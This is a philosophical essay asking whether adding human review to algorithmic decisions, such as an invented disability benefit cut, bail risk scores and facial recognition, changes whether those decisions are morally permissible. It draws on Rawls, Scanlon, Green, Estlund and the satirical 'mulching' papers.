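# Whether Human Review Changes the Morality of an Algorithmic Decision

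## The question, and what counts as a decision and as human review

Governments and companies use algorithms to decide, or to help people decide, who gets a loan, a visa, a welfare payment or bail. When critics object, the system's owners often add a person to approve the system before use, check its outputs or hear complaints afterwards. This practice is widespread. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) analyses 41 policy documents from across the world that require human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give guidance on it. People disagree about what the added person achieves, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how many mistakes reviewers catch. The rest of the disagreement is moral. If a decision would have been the same without human involvement, can that involvement still affect whether the decision was wrong?

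In an invented case, a government agency tops up the incomes of disabled people. It introduces a rule that reduces the top-up by a pound for every pound of other income above £900 a month, with no allowance for what a claimant spends on care. Ruth cannot wash or dress without help. She has a pension of £1,200 a month and a top-up of £500, and she pays a carer £600, which leaves her £1,100 for rent, food and heating that cost about £1,000. The agency's software applies the new rule, cuts her top-up to £200 and sends her a letter. No member of staff has looked at her file. Ruth is now £200 short each month, so she cuts the carer's hours and stays in bed three mornings a week. We will assume, as most people probably would, that the agency ought not to have done this to her.

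Another version of the case differs only in that an official reviews Ruth's file before the letter goes out. The official checks the pension figure against her bank record and the arithmetic against the rule, finds both correct, and signs. The official can send the file back if a figure is wrong but has no power to take the carer into account. The top-up still falls to £200 on the same day, and Ruth loses the same hours of care.

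With the signature, a person has read the file, and one more person might have to answer for the cut. But the amount of the cut and the mornings spent in bed are the same. It is harder to say whether the cut is any less wrong, partly because "decision", "review" and "unethical" each have several meanings.

### Decision, rule and procedure

A decision is what the agency does to Ruth, which is to take £300 a month from her. The decision rule is the general standard that determines which decision follows from which facts, in this case the pound-for-pound reduction. It might be written in a statute, in a policy manual or only in code. The procedure is how the agency gets from the facts to the decision, including who gathers the information, who or what applies the rule and who signs. The two versions of Ruth's case have the same decision and decision rule but different procedures.

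Ordinary speech blurs these distinctions. An essay from Machine Learning for Science (2021) describes someone who resolves to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 30% chance of rain, then checks a phone each morning and acts accordingly. On the definitions above, this person adopted a decision rule once and has acted under it every day since. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, draws a similar distinction between the "original" decision a university makes when it sets admissions criteria and the "derivative" decisions tutors make when they pick the applicants who best fit those criteria. It concedes that many real choices mix the two.

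A decision rule and the person or machine applying it can vary independently. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) gives the example of a lender that pulls an applicant's credit report and decides based on the score. Whether or not that procedure is fair, it could be much the same if a clerk or a computer carried it out. Software can also find a rule in data, for instance about which borrowers repay, and human staff can then apply it.

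The American philosopher John Rawls gave the classic reason for separating a rule from the acts under it, which is that they need different justifications. In an example from *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955), a son asks his father why J went to jail, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the answer has to be about protecting the public. A judge gives the first sort of answer and a legislator the second. The official who signs Ruth's cut is in the judge's position. The official can fully explain why Ruth lost money by saying that her pension is £1,200 and the limit is £900, but that doesn't explain why the rule leaves out care.

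### Where a person can review

Human review means that a person examines an algorithm or its outputs and has some power to change the result. Someone who must approve whatever the algorithm produces is therefore not a reviewer. Review can happen at three points, each of which limits what the reviewer can change.

In design review, people examine the algorithm itself, before or during its use, through approval, audit or impact assessment. They can rewrite the rule, correct the code or stop the agency from using the system. A design reviewer who noticed that the formula had no line for care could have spared Ruth and everyone in her position, but would not see a typing error in her file.

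In case review, a person examines a single output before it takes effect, as the official did. A case reviewer can stop a particular cut before it hurts anyone, but usually has to take the rule as given. An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, normally because the affected person asks for it. It can restore the £300 and perhaps secure arrears, but it can't undo the mornings Ruth has already spent in bed. Green also points out that many people lack the means or the knowledge to appeal.

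Other writers divide human review differently, which causes some confusion. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical research, uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who can intervene at any point in the decision cycle, and "human-on-the-loop" for one who intervenes during design and then monitors the system. Green criticises "human oversight", by which he means judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, so his target is mostly case review. His scepticism doesn't extend to design review, and he proposes a form of it instead, in which the public must review and approve a written justification before the agency may adopt the algorithm.

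### Application errors and rule errors

Here *f* stands for the true facts about a person, *R* for the decision rule, and *d* for the decision that person receives. So *R*(*f*) is the decision the rule requires when correctly applied to the true facts.

An application error is a wrong decision made because someone misapplied the rule or had the facts wrong, so that *d* differs from *R*(*f*). Suppose Ruth's pension is £700, but her file lists £1,200 because a clerk copied the figure from another claimant's record. Under the rule she should lose nothing, but she loses £300.

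A rule error is a wrong decision in which *d* equals *R*(*f*). The original case is a rule error because her pension is £1,200, the arithmetic is right, and the rule requires the cut, but she should not have suffered it.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) draws a closely related distinction, taken from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the decider applies the criteria inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the criteria. A coach who consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is arbitrary only in the second way. Rule error is broader than this second kind of arbitrariness, because a rule can serve the decider's goal and still be wrong. Choosing by sneaker colour does nothing for the coach's goal of winning, whereas the rule that cut Ruth's benefit may serve the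 agency's goal of saving money very well.

Suppose a reviewer checks only whether the decision conforms to the rule. The reviewer works out *R*(*f*), compares it with *d*, and objects if they differ. This catches application errors, but it can't catch rule errors, because in those the two are equal by definition. More care, training or time won't help, since the reviewer never considers whether *R* is a good rule. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) includes a proposal for this kind of review, which would check "whether decision rules were followed". Its attraction is that it protects a company's proprietary rights, since nobody has to open the black box.

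Checking for conformity can make things worse. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records Ruth's pension as £900, so the software leaves her top-up alone. By luck, she gets what she ought to get. A conscientious reviewer who then corrects the error causes the wrongful cut.

The line between the two kinds of error is not always sharp. Barocas and colleagues describe a system for assessing whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, in which one field asked about foot problems. An assessor entered none for one person because that person was an amputee. If we read the rule literally, the answer was true and the rule produced a bad result, but if we read it as its makers intended, the assessor misapplied it. Barocas and colleagues value human discretion in cases like this because a person can notice relevant information that the form has no field for, and can ask whether applying the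 rule mechanically defeats its purpose. A reviewer with that discretion will find some rule errors, but reading a rule by its purpose only helps when the purpose is sound. If the legislature left out care costs to save money, Ruth needs a reviewer with the power to depart from the rule or change it.

### Impermissible, blameworthy, illegitimate

Someone who calls the cut unethical may mean that the agency should not have made it, that somebody deserves blame for it, or that the agency had no standing to make it or made it in an unacceptable way.

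The first of these is a verdict about whether an act is permissible. Philosophers propose different tests for this. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) applies one of them to algorithmic systems. Under this test, an act is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subjected to it could reasonably endorse. Applying the test to Ruth's case means asking whether she could reasonably endorse a principle that counts every pound she receives without deducting what she must spend on getting dressed.

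Blame applies to people, and an act can be wrong without anyone being to blame. For example, a court may convict an innocent defendant even though everyone in the courtroom behaved well. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls this a miscarriage of justice in which the injustice "springs from no human fault". Conversely, an official who approves a proper cut out of spite deserves blame for something the agency was entitled to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* covers a dispute over "structural" injustice, which is supposed to arise from many people acting within accepted rules. Critics object that a charge of injustice is a grievance, and a grievance needs a culpable agent. Ruth's case can probably avoid this objection, since somebody wrote the rule, even if the official who signed is blameless.

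Legitimacy concerns the decider's standing and manner of deciding. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that those who hold power over others must use it for justified ends, in the right way, and be the right people to hold it. He calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards. Legitimacy, as applied to Ruth's agency above, covers the how and the who. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use the word only for the who, and their examples show how much it can differ from rightness. You might manage your friend's money much better than your friend does, and do it carefully and kindly, and still have no right to take it over. The apartheid government of South Africa was still illegitimate when it enforced the law against murder, but the enforcement was justified because preventing murder mattered more.

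In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) holds that new or newly intense power relations are permissible, all things considered, only if they meet standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority. If he is right, legitimacy and permissibility are still separate questions, but permissibility depends partly on legitimacy, so human review might affect permissibility by affecting legitimacy.

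### Whether rightness has a standard outside the procedure

If we call Ruth's cut wrong even though the agency followed its procedure, we assume a standard of rightness independent of that procedure. Whether such a standard exists depends on the kind of case, and Rawls distinguished three kinds.

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard of fairness and a procedure guaranteed to meet it. For example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, they will cut equal slices to get as much as they can, assuming a steady hand.

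Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result, but no procedure that is guaranteed to reach it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial. A trial should convict a defendant if and only if they committed the offence, but no set of trial rules will always produce that result.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the distribution of cash at the end is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. A distribution isn't fair just because fair bets *could* have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

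The *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* entry *Procedural justice* (2015) distinguishes procedures that are just because of the outcomes they yield, such as dividing a cake or holding a trial, from those whose outcomes are just because of the procedure, such as gambling or a lottery.

Benefit decisions look most like trials. A person in Ruth's position seems to be owed something, and the agency's procedure may or may not provide it. Still, it would be odd if justice fixed the sum to the pound. Perhaps it rules out leaving Ruth without the help she needs to get out of bed, and any figure a fair legislature chooses within the remaining range is equally just. Rawls allows for this mixture when he describes pure procedural justice as making the outcome just whatever it is, "at least so long as it is within a certain range". If a human check is one of the steps that make an outcome fair in the pure sense,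 skipping it matters even when the result would have been the same. Where an independent standard exists, we have to ask what the check is for.

### The independence claim

The independence claim is that adding or removing human review does not change whether a decision is permissible, provided the decision and its effects stay the same.

The claim is about pairs of cases like the two versions of Ruth's. It doesn't apply when a reviewer restores the £300, because that is a different decision. So someone can accept the claim and still want a lot of review to get better decisions.

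The claim also has two parts, and a person could accept one without the other. The first is that review cannot make an impermissible decision permissible, and the second is that the absence of review cannot make a permissible decision impermissible. Someone might think that no reviewer's signature could have made what the agency did to Ruth permissible, and also that nobody should go to prison on a machine's output, however accurate, unless a human has weighed the case. Because the claim covers every decision, one convincing pair of cases in which permissibility changes with the review would refute it.

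The strength of the independence claim depends on what counts as an effect. Suppose Ruth finds it less humiliating to know that a person read her file. If that is an effect, the two versions of her case differ in their effects, and the claim does not apply to them. Counting more things as effects makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about real agencies, where adding a reviewer nearly always changes something.

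The independence claim is often made alongside a weaker one, that human review frequently fails in practice. Green defends the weaker claim, concluding from the research that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require. Its main support is evidence that reviewers miss errors. The two claims are logically separate. If every reviewer caught every application error, that would refute the weaker claim without affecting the independence claim. Someone could also think most review today is useless and still hold that a human's considered judgment, where it really occurs, changes the morality of what an agency does. Green comes closer to the independence claim when he writes that governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, "even with human oversight". But that position is about adopting a system, and it leaves open whether review ever makes a moral difference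 to a single decision. Counting missed errors will not settle that question, because the independence claim concerns only cases in which the reviewer leaves the decision as it was.

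## The argument that review cannot make a wrong decision right

The official's signature leaves Ruth with the same £200 top-up and the same three mornings in bed. The main argument that it also leaves the cut just as wrong is short:

1. If a decision is wrong, facts about what it does to people make it wrong. The cut takes money that Ruth needs for washing and dressing, and the saving does not justify that.
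2. A review that leaves the decision and its effects as they were also leaves those facts as they were.
3. A reviewer's approval does not by itself justify doing such a thing to someone.
4. So the decision is still wrong after the review.

The argument fails without the point about approval. A new fact can sometimes justify an act without changing what the act physically does. A surgeon makes the same incision whether or not the patient has agreed to it, but the agreement matters because the body is the patient's. Perhaps Ruth could do something similar by giving up her claim to the £300, but the official can't give it up for her.

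If the argument works, it establishes only the first part of the independence claim, that review cannot make an impermissible decision permissible.

Approving is also an act, so if an official could have stopped Ruth's letter but signed it, somebody has to answer for the signature as well as the rule. How much this adds depends on what the official could have done. The official in Ruth's case can only send back wrong figures, and if a colleague would have signed an hour later anyway, refusing would not have helped her. An official who has the authority to waive the reduction, reads about the carer and still signs has much more to answer for.

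### Whether a signature is among the things that make an act right or wrong

Moral theories disagree about which facts make an act wrong, and consequentialists hold that only its consequences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the classic utilitarian version, in which an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done. On this view, a promise matters only because of what breaking it would do to people afterwards, and an official's signature on an algorithm's decision likewise matters only through its effects. It may matter a great deal if the official catches mistakes, but it can make no moral difference between two cases with the same effects.

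Some consequentialists value things besides pleasure and the absence of pain, such as fairness, friendship or respect for rights. One could add having a person consider one's case. The signed version of the cut would then contain something good that the unsigned version lacks. To make the cut right, though, that good would have to outweigh the serious harm of losing care and being left in bed three mornings a week.

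Rule consequentialists, who judge an act by the effects of a general rule covering acts of its kind, have a better reason to care about review. A general practice of checking files may prevent many mistakes, so an official who skipped a check might act wrongly even when the check would have found no mistake. But review still doesn't justify Ruth's cut. The rules with the best effects would presumably include an allowance for care, and checking the cut against a worse rule, however thoroughly, doesn't make it comply with the better ones.

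Kantians hold that we should never treat people merely as means, but always as ends in themselves. If the agency treats Ruth merely as a way to save money, an official who checks the arithmetic doesn't change that. It is harder to say whether the agency treats her as an end when an official reads about the carer, seriously considers what Ruth will lose, regrets it and signs.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from how the person decided to do it. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains the distinction with a Mafioso who pays for a meal only because he feels like showing off. The Mafioso gives no thought to his host's interests, but he acts permissibly because he hands over the money he owes. Conversely, Ruth's conscientious official thinks about her interests but still helps to take money that she could reasonably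 refuse to give up. Some philosophers make a separate argument that dignity requires a human decider whatever the result.

Scanlon's own theory is contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, it holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject, as a basis for informed and unforced agreement, would disallow it. To find out whether Ruth can reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it puts on her with the burden the alternatives would put on each other person individually. Under the agency's principle, she loses a good part of her care. An alternative that deducted care costs would count her income as £600, well under the £900 limit, and would cost each taxpayer a tiny fraction of £300 a month. On this view, many people's small burdens do not normally add up to outweigh one person's large burden, so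 her objection stands. She could not reasonably object if the only alternative left someone else unable to eat.

Now suppose the agency amends its principle to allow these cuts only when an official has signed. Ruth still loses as much as before, and her objection to the loss is just as strong.

But contractualists also let people object to how a principle imposes a burden. Someone can reasonably reject a principle that distributes burdens by race, even if a lottery would have imposed the same burden on somebody. Perhaps people can also object to receiving no human consideration. If so, the agency wrongs Ruth in two ways when nobody reads her file, and reading it removes one of those wrongs, but she still loses the care.

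This possibility shows a weakness in the argument's opening premise. If a person's *only* reasonable complaint were that nobody had considered their case, considering it would answer the complaint and make the same decision right. So anyone who uses the argument has to show that the complaint about a particular decision is about what happened to the person, which is easy in Ruth's case but won't always be.

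### Permissibility and blame

Careful review still seems to improve something, perhaps the reasons for which a decision is made. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that morality demands it. Gibbard is reviewing Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), a book about the difference between whether someone may do something and what their way of doing it means.

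On Scanlon's account, a person deciding what to do asks whether the act is permissible, and a critic may ask separately whether that person took the right considerations into account. People often confuse the two questions. If I break a promise to make money, a critic can call me selfish, but the act was wrong because I had promised.

Scanlon had defended this view earlier in *Intention and Permissibility*, a pair of papers by him and Dancy. He imagines a commander telling the prime minister about a planned raid on a munitions factory, which will kill some civilians living nearby. If asked whether the raid is permissible, the prime minister would not reply that it depends on the commander's intentions. In another example, which Scanlon takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller that will also hasten death. The doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the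 thought of the death. This is a serious moral fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

A spiteful official may likewise grant Ruth money she is owed. If the official's spite does not make that wrong, it is hard to see why a good attitude should make it right to take the money away.

Attitudes do matter for blame. As Lillehammer explains the theory, to blame someone is to judge that their reasons for acting reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude towards them in response. Ruth might therefore feel differently about an official who signed reluctantly than about one who signed because disabled claimants annoy him. Review can create these differences because it puts a person with their own reasons between the rule and the letter.

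Scanlon's thesis is about intentions, so it does not apply directly to review. A reviewer may do more than have intentions, for instance by phoning Ruth and listening to her. Scanlon also allows that intentions can matter indirectly. If a friend listens to your troubles while planning to turn them into a comic novel, the friend wrongs you by letting you confide under a false impression. An agency would wrong Ruth in a similar way if it told her that an officer had carefully considered her circumstances, when the officer had only checked a sum.

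Lillehammer thinks intentions sometimes matter more directly. Suppose I tell your friends, truthfully, that the judges threw you out of a talent contest, and I do it just to humiliate you. My intention to humiliate you seems enough to explain what is wrong with this. Or suppose an official asks to see your papers purely because he enjoys the power. You could reasonably think he wronged you, even though there may be nothing wrong with asking for papers.

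Scanlon resists such cases partly because he thinks permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and we can't simply choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer replies that we also choose our means by judging them reasonable. If that exempts our ends from questions of permissibility, it should exempt our means too, and then nothing we did as a means could be impermissible.

If Lillehammer is right about the papers, review could cure a wrong. Suppose a supervisor hears about the demand and confirms it for a proper reason, such as a routine check that applies to everyone. You show the same papers at the same desk, but the demand now seems permissible because the wrong lay entirely in the reason behind it. In his paper with Dancy, Scanlon says he has not ruled out every case in which an intention makes an act wrong, which leaves room for this one. Markoč (2016) defends the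 stricter view that intentions never make an act wrong in themselves. Neither view helps the agency, because the cut would leave Ruth in bed whatever anyone's reasons were.

### The mulching papers

The best-known illustration of the argument is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal*, in which Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pose as researchers helping a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, to improve a system that kills elderly people and turns them into food. The company at first paid the families of people who volunteered, but it ran short of volunteers. It then built an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties and analyses their photographs to pick out those who look over 60. Drones find these people and take them to a processing centre. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks the researchers for help. They apply a real and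 widely used framework, which requires an ethical algorithm to be fair, accountable and transparent.

To test for fairness, the engineers run the system on 900 photographs of employees and relatives. It selects white cisgender men much more often than anyone else. The engineers then collect data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the groups the system had selected less often, and add it to the model. This table gives the share of people selected for killing in some of the groups, before and after the fix.

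| | Cis men, before | Cis men, after | Trans women, before | Trans women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44.6% | 44.6% | 3.2% | 46.3% |
| Asian-American | 22.2% | 52.2% | 1.2% | 49.6% |
| African-American | 26.9% | 46.9% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Latino | 16.9% | 56.9% | 1.2% | 51.1% |
| Native American | 14.4% | 54.4% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 11.6% | 51.6% | 1.1% | 51.1% |

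The rates are now fairly close together, which the researchers count as a success. White cisgender men are no safer than before, and the rate for every other group has gone up. The simple average across the thirty groups Keyes and colleagues list has risen from about 9% to about 50%.

The researchers then add human checks. The drone now announces the selection, lists the variables and the person's score on each, and allows ten seconds for an objection. Anyone who objects discusses with a human operator whether the algorithm has overlooked anything about their age or usefulness to society, and the operator confirms or reverses the decision. After a killing, the company sends the relatives the serial numbers of the relevant food products and gives them 30 days to appeal. It can't bring the victim back, but it offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the company puts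 up warning signs and a website where people can try the model on their own photographs.

The system has a design review, a case review and an appeal, and the operator can overrule the software. If the software mistakes a man of 50 for a man of 70, the operator can save his life. But when the operator finds that the person on the line really is old and friendless, and confirms the decision, the company still murders that person.

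Keyes and colleagues make their serious point near the end, as an objection that their fictional selves dismiss. The objection is that the audit treated every moral problem as a fault in the data or the deployment, when the real problem was that "they're making people into sausage". Critics might say that researchers should oppose any such machine, "whether it is driven by an algorithm or a human". They might also condemn the researchers for giving the company scientific approval. On that view, the design reviewers also did wrong.

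Ten seconds is absurdly short and may add to a reader's horror at the story, but it would still be wrong to kill the victims if each had a year, a lawyer and a patient judge who assessed their age and friendships with perfect accuracy.

One might object that the public should have set the standard instead of the company. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Keyes and Hutson also worked on, depicts that arrangement in a parody of research on "pluralistic alignment", which aims to make language models reflect the values of different communities. A fictional firm gathers data from 32 communities and sells models with adjustable values, including options such as "Dignity-First Mulching". The closer a model's kill rate for each group is to the rate the community prefers, the better aligned the firm considers it. The firm also tests models on 4,000 scenarios,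 using a benchmark explicitly described as not measuring moral correctness, and certifies those that pass.

People selected for death have ten seconds to appeal. Software dismisses most appeals as misunderstandings or bad-faith attempts to avoid being killed, and passes complex ones to a "Human Values Specialist", who settles them by consulting the community's constitution and preferences. The specialist therefore checks whether the decision conforms to the rule. If a town prefers to kill its dissidents, the specialist will find nothing wrong when the firm kills one, even though the dissident hasn't approved of the killing.

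The sequel's criticism is narrower than its tone might suggest. Hong and colleagues doubt that treating values as a technical problem is enough if the resulting systems can still do harm, but they say in a note that they don't consider all alignment work evil.

### Ideal overseers

Green makes a similar argument about systems that governments use. Much of his article is about actual overseers, who he thinks can't do what policies require of them, but he also considers what would follow if they could. An ideal overseer would follow every accurate output and override every inaccurate or biased one. According to Green, this would prevent the harms that come from inaccuracy and bias, but not the harms of algorithms that violate human rights, expand surveillance or entrench inequity.

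Green's examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and pretrial risk assessment, which scores defendants to help judges decide whether to release them before trial. He notes that critics of these tools object to injustices that would persist, and might get worse, even if the tools became more accurate. For example, if the police use cameras to identify everyone at a protest and an officer checks each match, the better the officer does the job, the more complete the list of protesters will be. Green wants outright bans on uses like these.

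He could keep this argument even if better training made reviewers excellent at catching errors, though he would have to withdraw much of the rest of the article, because this argument doesn't rely on his evidence that overseers fail. It does rely on the premise that the systems violate rights or do some comparable injustice, which he supports mostly by citing other critics. Someone who thinks accurate risk scores don't wrong anyone could agree that review can't cure a rights violation but deny that the scores violate any rights.

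The argument also depends on what an ideal overseer may object to. An overseer who could refuse outputs on moral grounds could prevent the harm by refusing all of them, but then the agency might as well not have the system.

Green's example of a Black man wrongfully arrested in Detroit after an incorrect facial recognition match combines objections that human review could address with objections it couldn't. He says that no human oversight could make the police department's use of the system appropriate, but one of his reasons is that the system was wrong 96% of the time, by the police chief's own admission. An ideal overseer would have dealt with those errors. His other reasons, that using the system violated civil liberties and put Detroit's Black population under surveillance, would still apply.

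### Extreme cases and contested ones

Almost everyone agrees that killing people for food is wrong, so the satirists can take that for granted and concentrate on the review. Risk scoring is different because people disagree about whether a court may detain someone on the basis of, say, a 40% chance that they will commit another crime. The argument implies that a judge's agreement with the score won't make a wrongful detention right, but it can't settle whether the detention is wrong.

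People also disagree about why such a detention would be wrong. Some may object to locking people up for things they haven't done, and a judge who endorses the score doesn't answer that objection. Others may object that the score leaves out circumstances a court should consider. A judge who weighs those circumstances has answered this second objection, even if the defendant still goes to jail.

Green still considers human judgment relevant in contested cases. For algorithms that cross no red line, he would divide the work according to how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would leave a decision entirely to humans if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and mostly to the algorithm if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In between, he would keep humans in charge by default and use the algorithm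 only where research shows a benefit.

Green is more critical of *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from a risk tool called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. He argues that if the court would not allow the tool without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight. This criticism of the court may be fair, given the evidence about how judges use such scores. But it would be false as a general principle, because hospitals reasonably let trainee surgeons do operations under supervision that they may not do alone.

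The mulching papers do refute the claim that enough review can make every decision acceptable, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

### What the decider had reason to believe

Letting the trainee operate alone would be reckless even on a day when nothing goes wrong. This suggests that a check can matter morally without changing what happens. To see how, we need to distinguish what is right given all the facts from what is right given the decision-maker's evidence.

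Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, gives a standard example. Jill, a doctor, has to choose between two pills for a patient. She investigates carefully, and all her evidence indicates that pill A will cure the patient and pill B will kill, but in fact A will kill and B will cure. *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, by McHugh and Way, describes two views that disagree about such cases. Objectivists hold that how you ought to act depends on all the facts, so Jill ought to prescribe B. Perspectivists hold that it depends on your epistemic position, roughly what you know or have evidence for, so she ought to prescribe A.

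Consequentialism has the same split. *Consequentialism* (2020) describes someone who saves a baby that grows up to be the next Hitler. The rescue is wrong if we judge it by its actual consequences, but right if we judge it by those the rescuer could expect. Spelman, in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, observes that philosophers have traditionally formulated consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics in objectivist terms. That may be partly why the argument about review looks so secure when we test it against the leading theories.

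Suppose an agency applies a fair rule with software that gets the facts wrong in 5 of every 100 files it marks for a cut, and a reviewer would catch 4 of those 5 errors. The software gets Leon's facts right, so he loses his benefit with or without a reviewer. But review lowers the risk that the agency is cutting a benefit he is entitled to from one in twenty to about one in a hundred. If a wrongful cut could leave someone without food, and the check takes ten minutes, it may well be unreasonable to cut the benefit without it. So if "permissible" means permissible given the evidence, review can change whether the decision was permissible while the decision and its effects stay the same. The independence claim is false on that reading and can be defended only if it is restricted to objective permissibility.

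Scanlon's discussion of bombing contains a similar requirement. He supposes that a raid is permissible only if it has a military objective, the attackers take enough care to minimise civilian casualties, and the casualties they expect are proportionate to the objective. Attackers who took no precautions would act impermissibly if they bombed a munitions factory, even if, by luck, nobody outside it was hurt. But no amount of care makes it permissible to bomb civilians to demoralise the rest, because that raid has no military objective. Review can be such a precaution. An agency may need it before making a cut that it has good reason to make, but the review doesn't supply that reason.

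In the version of Ruth's case where her pension is really £700 but her file lists £1,200, suppose the official checks the figure with the pension provider, which repeats the mistake. The cut is still objectively wrong. But the agency is now in something like Jill's position, and we might think it acted reasonably.

In the original case, the pension figure is correct and the fault is in the rule, so confirming the figure gives the agency no new reason to think the cut is fair. If the file also contains the carer's invoices, the agency may have less of an excuse after the review, because an official has now read what the money was for.

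A design review might have produced more useful evidence. If the agency had asked disabled people about the rule before adopting it, somebody would probably have mentioned care costs. If they had all missed the problem and called the rule fair, the agency would have had some reason to think it was. That seems relevant to how much we should blame the agency, though Ruth would still have lost her care because of the rule.

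## The argument that how a decision is made is part of its morality

The objection to cutting Ruth's benefit concerns what the cut does to her. Many philosophers and lawyers think people can also wrong each other by how they reach a decision. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of choosing a life partner. You have a reason to choose well and a further reason to choose for yourself, even if your parents or a government data analyst would choose better. If something similar holds for benefits or bail, two decisions with the same result could differ morally because a human took part in only one of them.

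### Lotteries and votes

Suppose a housing office has ten flats and fifteen families who need them equally. It draws lots, and the Okafors are among the five families who lose. They have no complaint against the office, because nothing except the draw could settle which ten families should win. Now suppose the housing officer instead gives the flats to the first ten families on her list, who happen to be the ten who would have won the draw. The Okafors can now complain that they never had a chance. So whether an allocation is permissible can depend on the procedure even when the outcome is the same.

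This doesn't yet show that the procedure needs a human. A computer can draw the lots, and an official who could change the winners afterwards would make the draw less fair.

Voting needs people. Suppose a town is entitled to decide between a northern and a southern bypass, and either would be reasonable. The council buys software that perfectly predicts how every resident would vote, and it predicts a majority for the southern route. In the first case, the council builds that route without asking anyone. In the second, it puts the software's recommendation to a referendum, and the residents approve it by the predicted margin. The road is the same, but the residents can complain only in the first case that the council took a decision that belonged to them. The referendum counts as human review, since people examine the software's output and can reject it. If we accept the residents' complaint,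 the independence claim is false.

Leaving out the vote makes an otherwise acceptable road wrongful, and holding it removes that wrong, so both parts of the independence claim fail as worded. Someone who thinks that no signature could excuse the cut to Ruth's benefit has to make the narrower claim that review can't make a decision permissible when the objection is to what the decision does to somebody. The residents' objection was different, because they had nothing against the road.

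The vote can settle the matter only because both routes were reasonable. If the southern route ran through a family's house and the town voted to pay them nothing, the family could still say that the town owed them compensation.

An official's choice can sometimes settle a matter the way a vote does. Suppose a legislature gives each hardship officer £10,000 a year to spend on urgent cases, and there are more urgent cases than money. If an officer pays for one family's boiler rather than another's cooker, her choice makes that family the right one to pay. The same payment would be improper if a contractor's software made it without anyone's authority. But the officer has this power because the legislature gave it to her, and she can use it only to choose among cases that deserve the money, a kind of choice that Ruth's official did not have.

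### Democratic authority and constructed principles

The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), asks why votes have moral force. Fairness can't fully explain it, since tossing a coin between two policies would also be fair, and few people would want to settle tax law that way. Good judgment isn't enough either, because knowing better than others doesn't, in Estlund's view, entitle someone to rule them. He argues for what he calls epistemic proceduralism, the view that democratic laws have authority because the process that produces them tends to do better than chance and because we can justify that process in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Such a law can bind people even when it is mistaken, much as a mistaken jury verdict does.

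Estlund's view is a bigger problem for the argument about Ruth than the lottery is, because the lottery had no right answer. Estlund accepts that there is a right answer and says a good procedure can have authority even when it gets that answer wrong. If an elected legislature debated and passed the pound-for-pound rule, Ruth's official may have a duty to apply it.

But that duty would come from the legislature's vote, and the rule would have the same authority if software applied it and nobody read Ruth's file. The official's check has neither of the features Estlund relies on. It can't do better than chance at finding just benefit rules, because the official isn't allowed to consider whether the rule is just. Ruth also couldn't reasonably accept the check as a way of settling that question. If the agency's managers invented the rule without authority from the legislature, their employee's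 signature doesn't give it that authority.

Constructivism in metaethics gives procedure an even larger role. Constructivists hold that correct moral principles are the ones a suitable procedure would yield, so no standard of rightness exists beyond that procedure. The best-known model is Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing how rich, talented or healthy they will be. Someone who might need a carer has a strong reason to insist on an allowance for care costs.

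Even if Rawls's procedure determines what is right, it doesn't follow that a good enough review could do so too. His procedure is imaginary, and the people in it choose general principles under conditions that no real official could meet, since the officials at a benefits agency know they aren't claimants. Whether somebody signs Ruth's letter makes no difference to what people in the original position would choose.

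Sharon Street, a contemporary constructivist, doesn't use the imaginary meeting. On her view, what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values, but people can fail to notice what their values commit them to. An official who cares about disabled people's independence and approves the cut anyway may be mistaken by the standard of their own values, so approving the cut doesn't make it right.

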